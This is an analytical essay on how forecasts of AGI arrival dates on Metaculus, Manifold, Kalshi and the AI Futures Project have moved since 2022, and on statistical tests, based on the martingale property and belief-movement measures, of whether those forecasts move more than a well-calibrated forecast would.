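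The Chinchilla paper came out on 29 March, Yudkowsky's essay a few days later, PaLM on 4 April and DALL-E 2 on 6 April. The median forecast fell after all four, so the timing can't show which of them, if any, caused the drop.

Individual forecasting records would give much better evidence of whether the news or alarm caused the fall. If the news caused it, people with no connection to LessWrong should have moved their dates about as much as regular readers did, whereas if alarm caused it, the readers should account for most of the fall. An analyst would also want to separate people who revised an old forecast from those who first forecast that week, because a few dozen newcomers could have moved the recency-weighted median on their own.

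Chinchilla gave forecasters a reason to expect higher benchmark scores for the same computing power, but Yudkowsky's essay didn't. So if forecasts of benchmark scores jumped at the same time, that would favor the news explanation. A jump only in forecasts about AGI and catastrophe would favor the other explanation.

We can't tell from later snapshots whether the original fall in the median was a pure cascade. A burst of panic should fade, and the median never went back to the 2040s. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within a year of the fall, and either could have kept the median early in any case.

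One piece of evidence supports the news explanation. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecaster Eli Lifland recalls moving his median for AGI from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, because he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. So forecasters in early 2022 had expected progress to be slower than it was, and some move toward earlier dates was overdue. This explains the direction of the April fall better than its size or speed. Lifland had a few more months to think and actual benchmark results, and he moved by as many years as the Metaculus crowd had, but from a much later starting point.

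### From 2023 to early 2026

The weakly-general median next fell by more than seven years from its April 2022 figure, to 18 October 2025. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* copied that date from Metaculus when opening the market. The market page doesn't show when the market opened, but early 2023 is the most likely time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Some of the fall may have happened during the rest of 2022, so the drop in early 2023 could have been much smaller. Lifland's AGI median also moved, from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he names GPT-4 as a probable reason.

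The median then drifted to October 2027. It fell to December 2026 on 21 December 2024, one day after OpenAI announced o3, a model that did unusually well on difficult reasoning tests. The stricter median moved similarly, from July 2032 to April 2030 by February 2025. OpenAI had already shown the approach in September with an earlier model, o1, so o3 cannot be credited with all of this movement.

The stricter median moved later during 2025, to July 2032 by August and June 2033 by the end of October, more than three years later than in February. No single piece of bad news accounts for the change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a professional AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, gave several reasons for pushing back his own date that year, including a "pretraining slowdown", meaning smaller gains from training models on more data with more computing power. Most of the median's shift had probably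 happened by the time OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing, in August.

The median date for weakly general AI moved less. It slipped by sixteen months between December 2024 and March 2026, and so remained about two years away. A median date can drift later like this without any news, because time passes and the milestone isn't reached.

In early 2026 the stricter median reversed direction again, moving from April 2033 on 26 February to September 2032 on 15 March. This seven-month shift was much smaller than the earlier moves, but it took only 17 days. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and programmers were rapidly adopting AI agents that write code. A few weeks later, a small group of specialists cited both among their reasons for moving their own dates.

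### A small expert group reverses itself

The specialists, including forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland, work at the AI Futures Project. This nonprofit published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Unlike a crowd, they publish their reasons, so readers can see why their forecasts changed.

They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures are their medians, and those for April 2026 are calculated from the change they reported.

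| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Much of the AI Futures Project's move toward later dates came from rebuilding its model. The new version, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

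Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The three concluded that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously estimated. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an AI must complete before it could replace programmers, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

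Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August their dates had hardly changed and they felt somewhat more confident, partly because three methods of extrapolation had given Kokotajlo similar answers. The methods weren't fully independent, because the same person had guessed the inputs to all three. In a footnote, they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming what they already believed.

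The forecasters still disagreed a great deal. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three.

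All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI, as they defined it, before 2028. In January, Lifland's median for AGI had been 2035.

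In the winter, the group moved its forecasts to later dates, partly because it expected AI to help less with research. In November, it moved them sharply earlier because METR found more of that help than expected. The reversal came from new information about a quantity the group had identified in advance, which makes it easier to defend than the April 2022 move, when nobody had written down what the news should change.

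In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of such updates but thought that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. He noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a public document six weeks before METR's report. If he is right, much of the November move should have come in September, and it arrived all at once because people trusted METR more than Anthropic. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

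A dozen forecasters moving their dates after the same redacted report shouldn't count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders had to rely on METR's reading of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also describes a small community in which the same people appear repeatedly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano, who was giving some of the most alarming public forecasts that month.

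The November revision also differs from the earlier ones in what it forecasts. Until August, only some of the authors allowed for a possible government slowdown. Since then, they have all assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which makes early dates more likely. The headline milestone also changed, from the automated coder to the superhuman researcher. Both changes make the size of the forecast's move harder to measure, though neither can explain a move of several years in less than three months.

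### "AGI" on four sites

In early 2026, Metaculus, Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold all had forecasts of "AGI". The figures don't all come from the same month, so the closest available comparison spans January to April.

| Site | What it forecast | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | 40% | January |
| Polymarket | AGI by 2027 | 9% | Early 2026 |
| Metaculus | First system to pass the four strict tests | Median April 2033 | 26 February |
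| Metaculus | First weakly general system | Median April 2028 | About March |
| Manifold | Same four strict tests as Metaculus | Mean 2036 | April |

TechBullion reported the Kalshi and Polymarket prices but not the contracts' rules. This is a serious omission because a contract that pays out when a company announces AGI is a bet on what the company will say, and it would pay out even if no robot could assemble a model car.

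The three-year difference between Manifold and Metaculus can be explained by their use of different averages, but not by wording, because both used the same text. Manifold's figure is a mean, and a small chance of very late dates can pull a mean much higher than a median, which is what Metaculus reports. The Metaculus forecast does have a long tail, with a quarter of its probability after June 2045 in the October snapshot. Manifold's market also had only 23 traders.

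Forecasts differ much more when both the definition and the forecasters change. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AI predictions can be scored, compares several from that year. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and experienced forecasters when AI would outperform the top 10% of human specialists at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median answer was 2050. The *State of AI Report*, an investor's annual review, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

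The panel's median was about 17 years later than the Metaculus one, even though the panel's definition doesn't require a robot, which should make it easier to meet. But the panel's definition also covers nearly all office work and limits cost, while Metaculus requires four demonstrations. An AI could meet either definition without meeting the other, so the gap doesn't show that either group made a mistake. Some Manifold traders think the Metaculus tests are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026, though with only seven traders.

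### Do the numbers fit together?

Some forecasts contradict each other, whatever happens with AI. If every system that passes a strict test also passes an easy one, passing the strict test by a given date can't be more likely than passing the easy one by then. A milestone also can't be more likely to be reached by 2027 than by 2030. And if OpenAI has a 40% chance of building AGI by 2030, the chance that someone does must be at least 40%.

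The last of these checks shows the clearest conflict. TechBullion reports that the Metaculus crowd gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A straight line between those points gives about 31% by the start of 2030 and 37% by the end. Both figures are lower than the chance Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI alone, even though the Metaculus forecast covers every developer. If both sites had defined AGI the same way, a trader could have expected to profit from the difference. They almost certainly didn't, so the conflict mostly shows that the two forecasts shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

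An older pair of forecasts agrees more closely. In March 2025, Manifold gave "weak AGI" a 29% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Metaculus snapshots from December 2024 and July 2025 imply about 31% and 25%. The agreement is a little surprising because the two sites used different criteria, and Manifold's required only that industry experts agree that weak AGI had arrived. But at least one Manifold trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in the Metaculus criteria, and so was forecasting those criteria instead.

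On Metaculus itself, the August 2025 snapshots pass the test at the quartiles and the median, where weakly general AI always comes first, but fail it in the far tail. Forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that weakly general AI would arrive after 2200, but only a 1.4% chance that the stricter system would arrive after 2199. This is logically possible, because the stricter question doesn't mention the Atari game, so a system could pass it without passing the easier one. A more likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions. The 0.9-point gap is also small enough that one forecaster could have caused all of it.

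On a third Metaculus question, forecasters in October 2025 expected superintelligence 32.8 months after weakly general AI. This is compatible with the AGI forecast if roughly lognormal curves are fitted to the published ranges and the wait for weakly general AI is treated as independent of the wait from there to superintelligence. The median for superintelligence is then about 2033, close to the AGI median. Simply adding 32.8 months to the weakly-general median gives July 2030, three years before the AGI median, which would be a contradiction because a superintelligence ought to qualify as AGI. But medians don't add up when the distributions have long tails. Even with the 2033 estimate, the forecasts leave almost no time between an AI that can build a model car and one that outperforms people at everything.

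## How much should a well-calibrated forecast move?

In April 2022 the expected wait for weakly general AI fell from about 20 years to about 10 within a week. To judge whether that was too much, we need to know how far a good forecast would have moved. For yes-or-no questions, we can work this out from probability theory without knowing anything about AI, but it is harder for questions about dates.

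### Why nobody should be able to predict the next change

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will release a certain model this year. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the company will announce a release date at an event tomorrow, which would raise her forecast to 60%. If it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 20%. The average of her possible forecasts for tomorrow is ¼ × 60% + ¾ × 20%, or 30%, the same as her forecast today. If the average were 35%, she would already have reason to forecast 35% today.

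By the law of total expectation, an event's current probability equals the average of its probabilities after everything you might learn, weighted by how likely you are to learn it. If p(t) is the probability of the event given everything known at time t, then the expected value of p(t+1), given what is known at time t, is p(t). A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Aldous (2013) explains in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* that the result holds for any event and any growing body of information.

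The property applies to the average change, so the direction of the next change can still be quite predictable. On a question about whether a lab will claim AGI by December, a good forecast falls slightly in most weeks, because a week has passed without a claim. Occasionally it jumps to near 100%. The rare large rises balance the many small falls, so a long run of small declines is not in itself a sign that the forecasters are slow.

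Opinion polls can move predictably. A candidate's lead, for example, often grows after a party convention and then shrinks again. In the discussion of *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one reply points out that polls tend to return to their average but that a forecast should already allow for this. A later post, *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023), cites simple poll averages as forecasts that violate the martingale property because they rise and fall with predictable movements in the polls.

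Whether a change was predictable also depends on what the predictor knew. Someone at METR who had seen its findings on Anthropic before publication could have guessed that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project would move its dates earlier. The AI Futures Project didn't have those findings, so this doesn't count against it. The move would count against the group if anyone could have predicted it from public information, which is roughly Mowshowitz's complaint.

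Aldous treats the martingale property of market prices as a hypothesis to check against data. It can fail because tying up money costs traders interest. A trader who is certain that an event won't happen can sell a contract at 3 cents, but has to deposit 97 cents until it resolves. If that takes years, the interest lost on the 97 cents can exceed the 3-cent profit. Low prices on distant milestones can therefore stay too high and drift down predictably. The property can also fail because people may pay extra for insurance. A programmer who fears losing work to AI might pay 12 cents for a contract on fast progress that she thinks is worth 10.

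### How calibration differs

A forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring a lot of information. In the earlier example, Ben gave all ten milestones a 40% chance and was calibrated without knowing anything about any of them.

A forecaster can be calibrated every day and still make forecasts that move predictably. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance, and Dana receives one report about it on Monday and another on Tuesday. Each report has an independent 80% chance of being right. On Monday, Dana reads the first report and forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on which way it points. On Tuesday, she forgets the first report and does the same with the second.

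Dana is calibrated on both days, since the milestones she gives 80% happen 80% of the time. But when she says 80% on Monday, her Tuesday forecast averages only 61%, and anyone who knows her habits could predict that average drop. A forecaster who remembered both reports would go from 80% to 94% if the second agreed with the first, and to 50% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, those two results average 80%.

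A crowd can behave like Dana even if none of its members forgets anything. On a Metaculus question with 298 forecasts, the newest 23 hold half the weight. If newcomers react mainly to this week's news, their forecasts will partly erase the effect of last week's news on the community prediction.

### The movement identity

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a measure of how much a forecast should move. They compare belief movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, with uncertainty reduction, which is the fall in p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

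Suppose a forecast changes from p to q. The movement is (q − p)². The uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), which rearranges to (q − p)² − (1 − 2p)(q − p). Subtracting the second from the first leaves the excess movement:

excess movement = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

The forecaster already knows p, so (1 − 2p) is a fixed number. By the martingale property, q − p averages zero, so their product, the excess movement, also averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals expected uncertainty reduction. This also holds for the sum of any number of changes. When a question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over its whole life is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

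Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a forecast of whether both will land heads.

| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | **0.1875** |

The average equals 0.25 × 0.75, as it should. Two paths have more movement than that and two have less, so the identity is most useful when applied to many questions at once.

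Squaring the changes is essential because their absolute sizes can add up to any total when a forecast moves back and forth in tiny steps, even if the forecaster makes no mistakes.

Under this formula, excess movement is positive when a forecast moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away, so it averages above zero for forecasters who, like Dana, keep moving back toward 50%. But a step that starts at exactly 50% always has zero excess movement, so on that step the measure can't detect the mistake of someone who would go from 50% to 75% after any news, good or bad.

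A forecast can also move the right amount on average and still be nearly useless because it ignores new information. Suppose Ben keeps his forecast at 40% until each question resolves. His movement is 0.36 when the milestone happens and 0.16 when it doesn't. If four of the ten milestones happen, his average movement is 0.24, which is the right amount for a forecast that starts at 40% (0.4 × 0.6).

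### From a yearly total to a daily change

A question that starts at 30% has an expected total squared movement of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Spread evenly over 365 days, that is 0.000575 a day, and the square root gives a typical daily change of about 2.4 percentage points. Many people would expect a careful forecaster to move less than this on an ordinary day.

Thomas Kwa makes a similar calculation in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. If someone's probability of an AI catastrophe starts at 50% and moves in steps of one percentage point, it takes an average of about 2,500 steps to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that means four or five steps a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice, because much of the evidence will come in a few large pieces. He says he isn't urging people to make more small updates.

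When news arrives unevenly, a well-calibrated forecast can move much more or less than average. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of happening within the year, is equally likely to happen at any moment until it does, and gives no warning. In the 70% of cases where it doesn't happen, the forecast slides from 30% to zero by about a tenth of a percentage point a day, and its total movement is only about 0.0003. In the other 30%, the forecast jumps to 100%, and its movement averages about 0.70. The overall average is still 0.21.

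A forecast that barely moves on a single question is not evidence of a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without some assumption about how news arrives, no amount of movement on one question is too small for a rational forecaster.

### One forecast that keeps swinging

A forecast that goes 50%, 80%, 50%, 80%, 50% has made four changes of 30 points, for a movement (the sum of squared changes) of 0.36, but it is as uncertain as when it started. A well-calibrated forecast that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 over its whole life. This one has already exceeded that, and the expected movement before it resolves is another 0.25.

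A good forecaster will seldom produce this path. From 50%, a forecast can rise to 80% in at most 62.5% of cases, because 80% of the cases that rise must end in yes and only half of all cases do. From 80%, it can fall back to 50% in at most 40% of cases, because half of the cases that fall must end in no and only 20% of the cases at 80% do. The chance of the whole path is therefore at most 0.625 × 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4, or one in sixteen.

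One in sixteen is low enough to make a reader suspicious, but a platform with hundreds of questions could have many such paths even if its forecasters made no mistakes. Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above 2.69 in a single path starting at 50% is evidence against rational updating at the 5% level. Reaching that would take thirty changes of 30 percentage points. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would still take fifteen such changes. Pooling many forecasts gives a much stronger test, and they used it to find about 20% too much movement in a large set of individual geopolitical forecasts.

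Aldous offers a check for markets in which exactly one of several candidates will win. Suppose a trader buys a contract on each candidate when its price reaches 20 cents, sells if the price falls to 10, and buys again if it returns to 20. The trader gains 80 cents on the eventual winner and loses 10 cents on every fall. If prices are a martingale, these bets break even on average, so there should be an average of eight falls from 20 to 10.

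Aldous tried this on the 2012 race for the Republican presidential nomination, in which one candidate after another surged and collapsed, and he counted seven falls. Most commentators thought this pattern was highly unusual.

The same reasoning applies to contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. If every company starts below 50% and prices move without large jumps, two companies on average should reach 50% at some point. A month in which the favorite loses its lead is therefore normal.

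### As the deadline approaches

Some questions are still wide open near their deadline, and their forecasts have to move faster. Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026), in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, give a formula for the expected squared change over a short interval. For each unit of time, it is:

p(1 − p)/τ + K × ν(V) × s²/4

The first term divides the remaining uncertainty evenly over τ, the time left until resolution. At 50% with 30 days left, it gives a variance of 0.25/30 a day, or a typical daily change of about 9 points.

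| Current forecast | One year left | 30 days left | 7 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 points a day | 9.1 | 18.9 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

Under the first term alone, the average squared change across all forecasts stays the same throughout the year, so these figures don't mean that the average forecast speeds up. By the final month, many forecasts will be close to 0% or 100% and will hardly move.

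The second term covers information that reaches the price through trading. In this term, s is the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, V is the trading volume, ν is a function that converts volume into a rate of informative trades, and K is a constant estimated from data. Market makers lose money to traders who know more than they do, so they make up for it by selling at a higher price than they buy. If the gap is 4 cents, one trade should change a sensible estimate by about 2 points, half the gap. The term squares this change and multiplies it by the rate of informative trades.

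Adding the term doesn't increase the expected movement over a contract's life. If informed traders move the price early, on average they leave less uncertainty to resolve later.

Xi and colleagues tested the formula on hourly Kalshi prices from August 2021 to April 2026. Each month, they fitted their models to all the earlier data and then forecast how far each price would move in the next hour. This gave them about 6.8 million forecasts on 41,348 contracts. They scored each model's 95% prediction intervals by their width, plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which a price fell outside the interval, and gave more weight to hours with more trading.

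The standard models in the comparison use only past price changes. One of them, GARCH, is common in finance and predicts large moves after other large moves.

| Model | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GARCH | 0.736 |
| Past volatility over an hour, a day and a week | 0.687 |
| First term only | 0.646 |
| Both terms | 0.623 |
| Both terms, scaled by GARCH | 0.591 |

The first term alone beat GARCH by 12%, even though it has no constants to estimate. Using both terms increased the improvement to 15%, and scaling them by GARCH increased it to 20%. On a second score, which measures the accuracy of the predicted variance more directly, the first term alone only matched GARCH.

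The results give less support to the 9-point figure for a contract with a month left. The first term was the best of the main models in the final two hours, but it did worse than GARCH between four hours and four days before resolution. More than a day before resolution, the size of price moves hardly depended on the time remaining, whereas the first term implies steadily smaller moves the more time remains.

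Sports made up 77% of the volume in the data. The exchange has no AI category, and Science and Technology, probably the nearest match, accounted for only 2.6% of the hours. AI companies also often release models with little notice, so I expect prices on AI contracts to move in bursts more than the formula's smooth first term implies.

Xi and colleagues also assume that prices are a martingale. Their results show that the formula predicts the size of price moves well, but they don't show whether those moves were justified.

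Other formulas are compatible with the martingale property. *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) models the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and allows for sudden jumps. In this model, the martingale property determines the average drift in the log-odds but not the size of the moves.

Log-odds are generally not a martingale. If a forecast of 10% is equally likely to have its odds doubled or halved, it will move to 18.2% or 5.3%, which average 11.7%, not 10%. A test of whether changes average zero should therefore use probabilities, even if the forecasters think in odds.

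### Why median dates behave differently

Most headlines about AGI forecasts give a median date, which need not be a martingale because the law of total expectation applies only to means.

Suppose a milestone has a constant hazard of 5% a year. Until it happens, the chance of it happening in the next short interval is 5% times the interval's length in years. The chance that it still hasn't happened after T years is e^(−0.05T), which falls to one half after 13.9 years. A forecast made on 1 January 2027 should therefore have a median date of November 2040.

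If the milestone isn't reached in 2027, the hazard is still 5% and the median is still 13.9 years away, so the median date moves to November 2041. The date moves a year later every year the milestone isn't reached, even if there is no bad news and no one changes their mind about AI. If the milestone is reached, the date immediately moves to the present.

The table compares three ways of summarizing this forecast.

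| Summary | 1 January 2027 | A year later, if it hasn't happened (95.1%) | A year later, if it has (4.9%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 1 January 2037 | 39.3% | 36.2% | 100% | 39.3% |
| Mean date | January 2047 | January 2048 | Mid-2027 | January 2047 |
| Median date | November 2040 | November 2041 | Mid-2027 | February 2041 |

The probability and the mean date both average out to their starting values, but the median date is expected to move more than three months later over a year, even after allowing for the chance that the milestone happens.

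A breakthrough can also move the median date earlier without the milestone happening. If news doubles the hazard from 5% to 10% a year, the median wait falls from 13.9 years to 6.9, which moves the median date from November 2040 to December 2033. The chance of reaching the milestone within a year rises only from 4.9% to 9.5%.

Not all real forecasts follow the constant-hazard pattern. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI came close between December 2024 and March 2026, when it moved sixteen months later in about fifteen months. But according to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, so his expected wait had roughly halved. A forecaster's date can stay fixed like this if they expect a trend to reach a certain level around then, or if good news happens to offset the passing time. An unchanged date may therefore involve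 more changes of mind than one that slips steadily.

Mean dates are a martingale, but you have to know the variance to judge how much they should move. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of changes in an expected quantity could come from a rational forecaster if the range of possible values is wide enough. The expected movement equals the fall in the variance. In the constant-hazard example, the standard deviation is 20 years, so the expected total movement is 400 squared years, all from a single 20-year jump when the milestone arrives. On the main Metaculus AGI question, the variance depends heavily on how forecasters spread the 1.4% of their probability that lies after 2199, and nobody can estimate that spread well.

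### Using the probability of a fixed date

It is better to choose a date and follow the probability that the milestone will happen by then, which turns a date forecast into a yes-or-no forecast. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) shows that this probability is a martingale, so its squared changes have the usual expected total of p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

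The chosen date has to stay fixed. "AGI within ten years" covers a later period each time someone asks, so its probability can change for the same reason that the median date moves later.

Small changes in the probability of AGI by a given date can shift the median by years if the forecast is spread over many years. In August 2025 the Metaculus AGI forecast had a median of July 2032 and put another quarter of its probability between then and December 2041, or about 2.7 percentage points a year. If the chance of AGI by July 2032 falls from 50% to 45%, the median has to move about two years later to make up the missing 5 points. The probability is more concentrated before the median, at about 5.3 points a year, so a 5-point rise would move the median only about one year earlier.

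Changes that look dramatic as dates can therefore be modest as probabilities. Between February and October 2025, the same median moved from April 2030 to June 2033. If we interpolate linearly between the published quartiles, the probability of AGI by April 2030 fell from 50% to about 33%, a drop of about 17 points. If the remaining uncertainty about whether AGI would arrive by then had resolved evenly over time, a typical change over those months would have been about 19 points. A good forecast could be expected to move about this much, even though the median slipped by more than three years.

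In one week of April 2022, by contrast, the median wait for weakly general AI fell from 20 years to 10. Assuming a constant hazard, that raises the chance of arrival within ten years from 29% to 50%. A typical weekly change would be about 2 points if news arrived evenly over the decade. The 21-point rise made up about a fifth of the movement the forecast should have had in ten years.

A good forecast could still have done this, since it could make up to about five such jumps per decade on average. But five would account for all the expected movement, so the forecast would have to stay almost still the rest of the time.

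## Do the forecasts move more than they should?

A single jump, such as the one in April 2022, rarely shows whether anyone made a mistake. The available tests therefore pool many forecasts and divide their average movement (the sum of squared changes in the probability p) by the average fall in their uncertainty, p(1 − p). This ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 1.2 means the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty can justify.

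### Volunteers, an algorithm and a betting exchange

Augenblick and Rabin calculated this ratio for three very different sources of probabilities.

| Source | Probabilities | Events | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting geopolitics, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs baseball algorithm, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair prices during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 7.4 million | 286,257 | 1.05 |

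The 3,408 volunteers came from scientific societies, research centers and alumni lists. The organizers paid them regardless of accuracy. About 64% of them changed their forecasts too much, and this seems to have been a habit. Among people who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second.

Careless entries can also inflate the ratio, because random errors with a standard deviation of σ add about 2σ² to the movement at each step. But such errors could explain the whole excess only if the typical error on a forecast of 50% were about 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

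People can get a ratio above 1 by reacting too strongly to new evidence, or by forgetting some of what they already knew, as Dana did with Monday's report. Even a little forgetting can raise the ratio. In a simulation with 20 periods, people who gave their earlier beliefs 95% of the proper weight had a ratio of 1.14, and those who gave them 85% had a ratio of 1.66. People who react too weakly to new evidence tend to get a ratio below 1.

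FanGraphs estimates a baseball team's chance of winning from what happened in similar situations over the previous decade. Its estimates moved 7% too little, possibly because the game had changed. If teams with a late lead won 90% of the time in the old records but now win nearly 100% of the time, FanGraphs' estimate for the leading team will be too low until the game ends.

Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came closest to moving the right amount. Their excess movement fell from 4.6% to 1.2% when Augenblick and Rabin removed trades smaller than 1% of the average size, so most of it came from very small bets.

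The 20% figure describes individual forecasters, and a crowd's median can be much steadier than its members' forecasts. Individual errors largely cancel out when people overreact at different times, but not when a product launch makes everyone overreact at once.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most news about a milestone that is years away is weak evidence. If the pattern holds for AI, forecasts of AGI should move too much after ordinary announcements and too little after decisive events.

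### Grilo's test on Metaculus

In March 2023 the researcher Vasco Grilo applied the same test to Metaculus's community predictions on 5,335 questions, including 199 about AI. He used only predictions from the second half of each question's open period, because he suspected that earlier ones were less reliable. The ratios in the table come from dividing his averages.

| | All questions | AI questions |
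|---|---|---|
| Mean belief movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Mean uncertainty reduction | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Mean excess movement | 0.0047 | 0.0075 |
| Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| Mean p-value | 0.425 | 0.413 |

On these figures, the AI forecasts moved about 50% too much, twice the excess for Metaculus as a whole. Grilo nevertheless concluded that he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were updated correctly, because the average p-values were far above 0.05.

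That conclusion doesn't follow, because Grilo's p-values, taken at face value, reject the hypothesis that every forecast was updated correctly. Under that hypothesis, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Across 199 independent questions, an average of 0.413 is about four standard errors too low.

A p-value from a single question is unreliable when the forecast has hardly moved. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, but the average question here had a movement of about 0.02.

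Pooling the questions solves this problem. Total movement was about 4.4 for the AI questions and about 127 for all the questions together. The averages also limit the standard error of the pooled excess. Each change contributes (1 − 2p) times its size to the excess, and (1 − 2p) is always between −1 and 1. For correct forecasts, the variance of a question's excess is therefore at most its expected movement. That makes the standard error at most 0.0021 for all questions and 0.0105 for the AI questions.

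The overall excess of 0.0047 is therefore at least 2.2 standard errors above zero, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the questions were independent. They aren't fully independent, because one piece of news can move many of them. The AI excess may be only 0.7 standard errors above zero, so 199 questions are too few to show that AI forecasts move too much, let alone that they do so more excessively than the others. Grilo's average z-scores, which give equal weight to questions that barely moved and questions that swung widely, show no overall excess, so a minority of questions with large swings probably accounts for most of the 0.0047.

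A more serious problem is that p(1 − p) measures uncertainty only for yes-or-no questions. Grilo put the answers to date and quantity questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and seems to have included them in the averages. Suppose the median on a date question moves from 20% to 25% of the way along the scale because time has passed and the milestone hasn't arrived. The formula gives an excess movement of 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03, which is four times the AI average, even though nobody has made a mistake. Only 33 of the 50 resolved AI questions had a Brier score, which exists only for yes-or-no questions, so the AI group may have included many date and quantity questions.

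Grilo also calculated the ratio for each question and averaged the results, which gave −3.9 for AI and −43.1 overall. Movement can't be negative, so these averages don't measure how much forecasts moved. They come from questions whose uncertainty hardly changed or slightly increased. A question with a movement of 0.01 and an uncertainty reduction of −0.0001 adds −100 to the sum.

### Do forecasts that move more score worse?

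Across the 33 AI questions with Brier scores, forecasts with more excess movement tended to be less accurate. The correlation between excess movement and Brier score, where higher is worse, was 0.36 (p = 0.04). It was 0.26 across 1,374 questions of all kinds.

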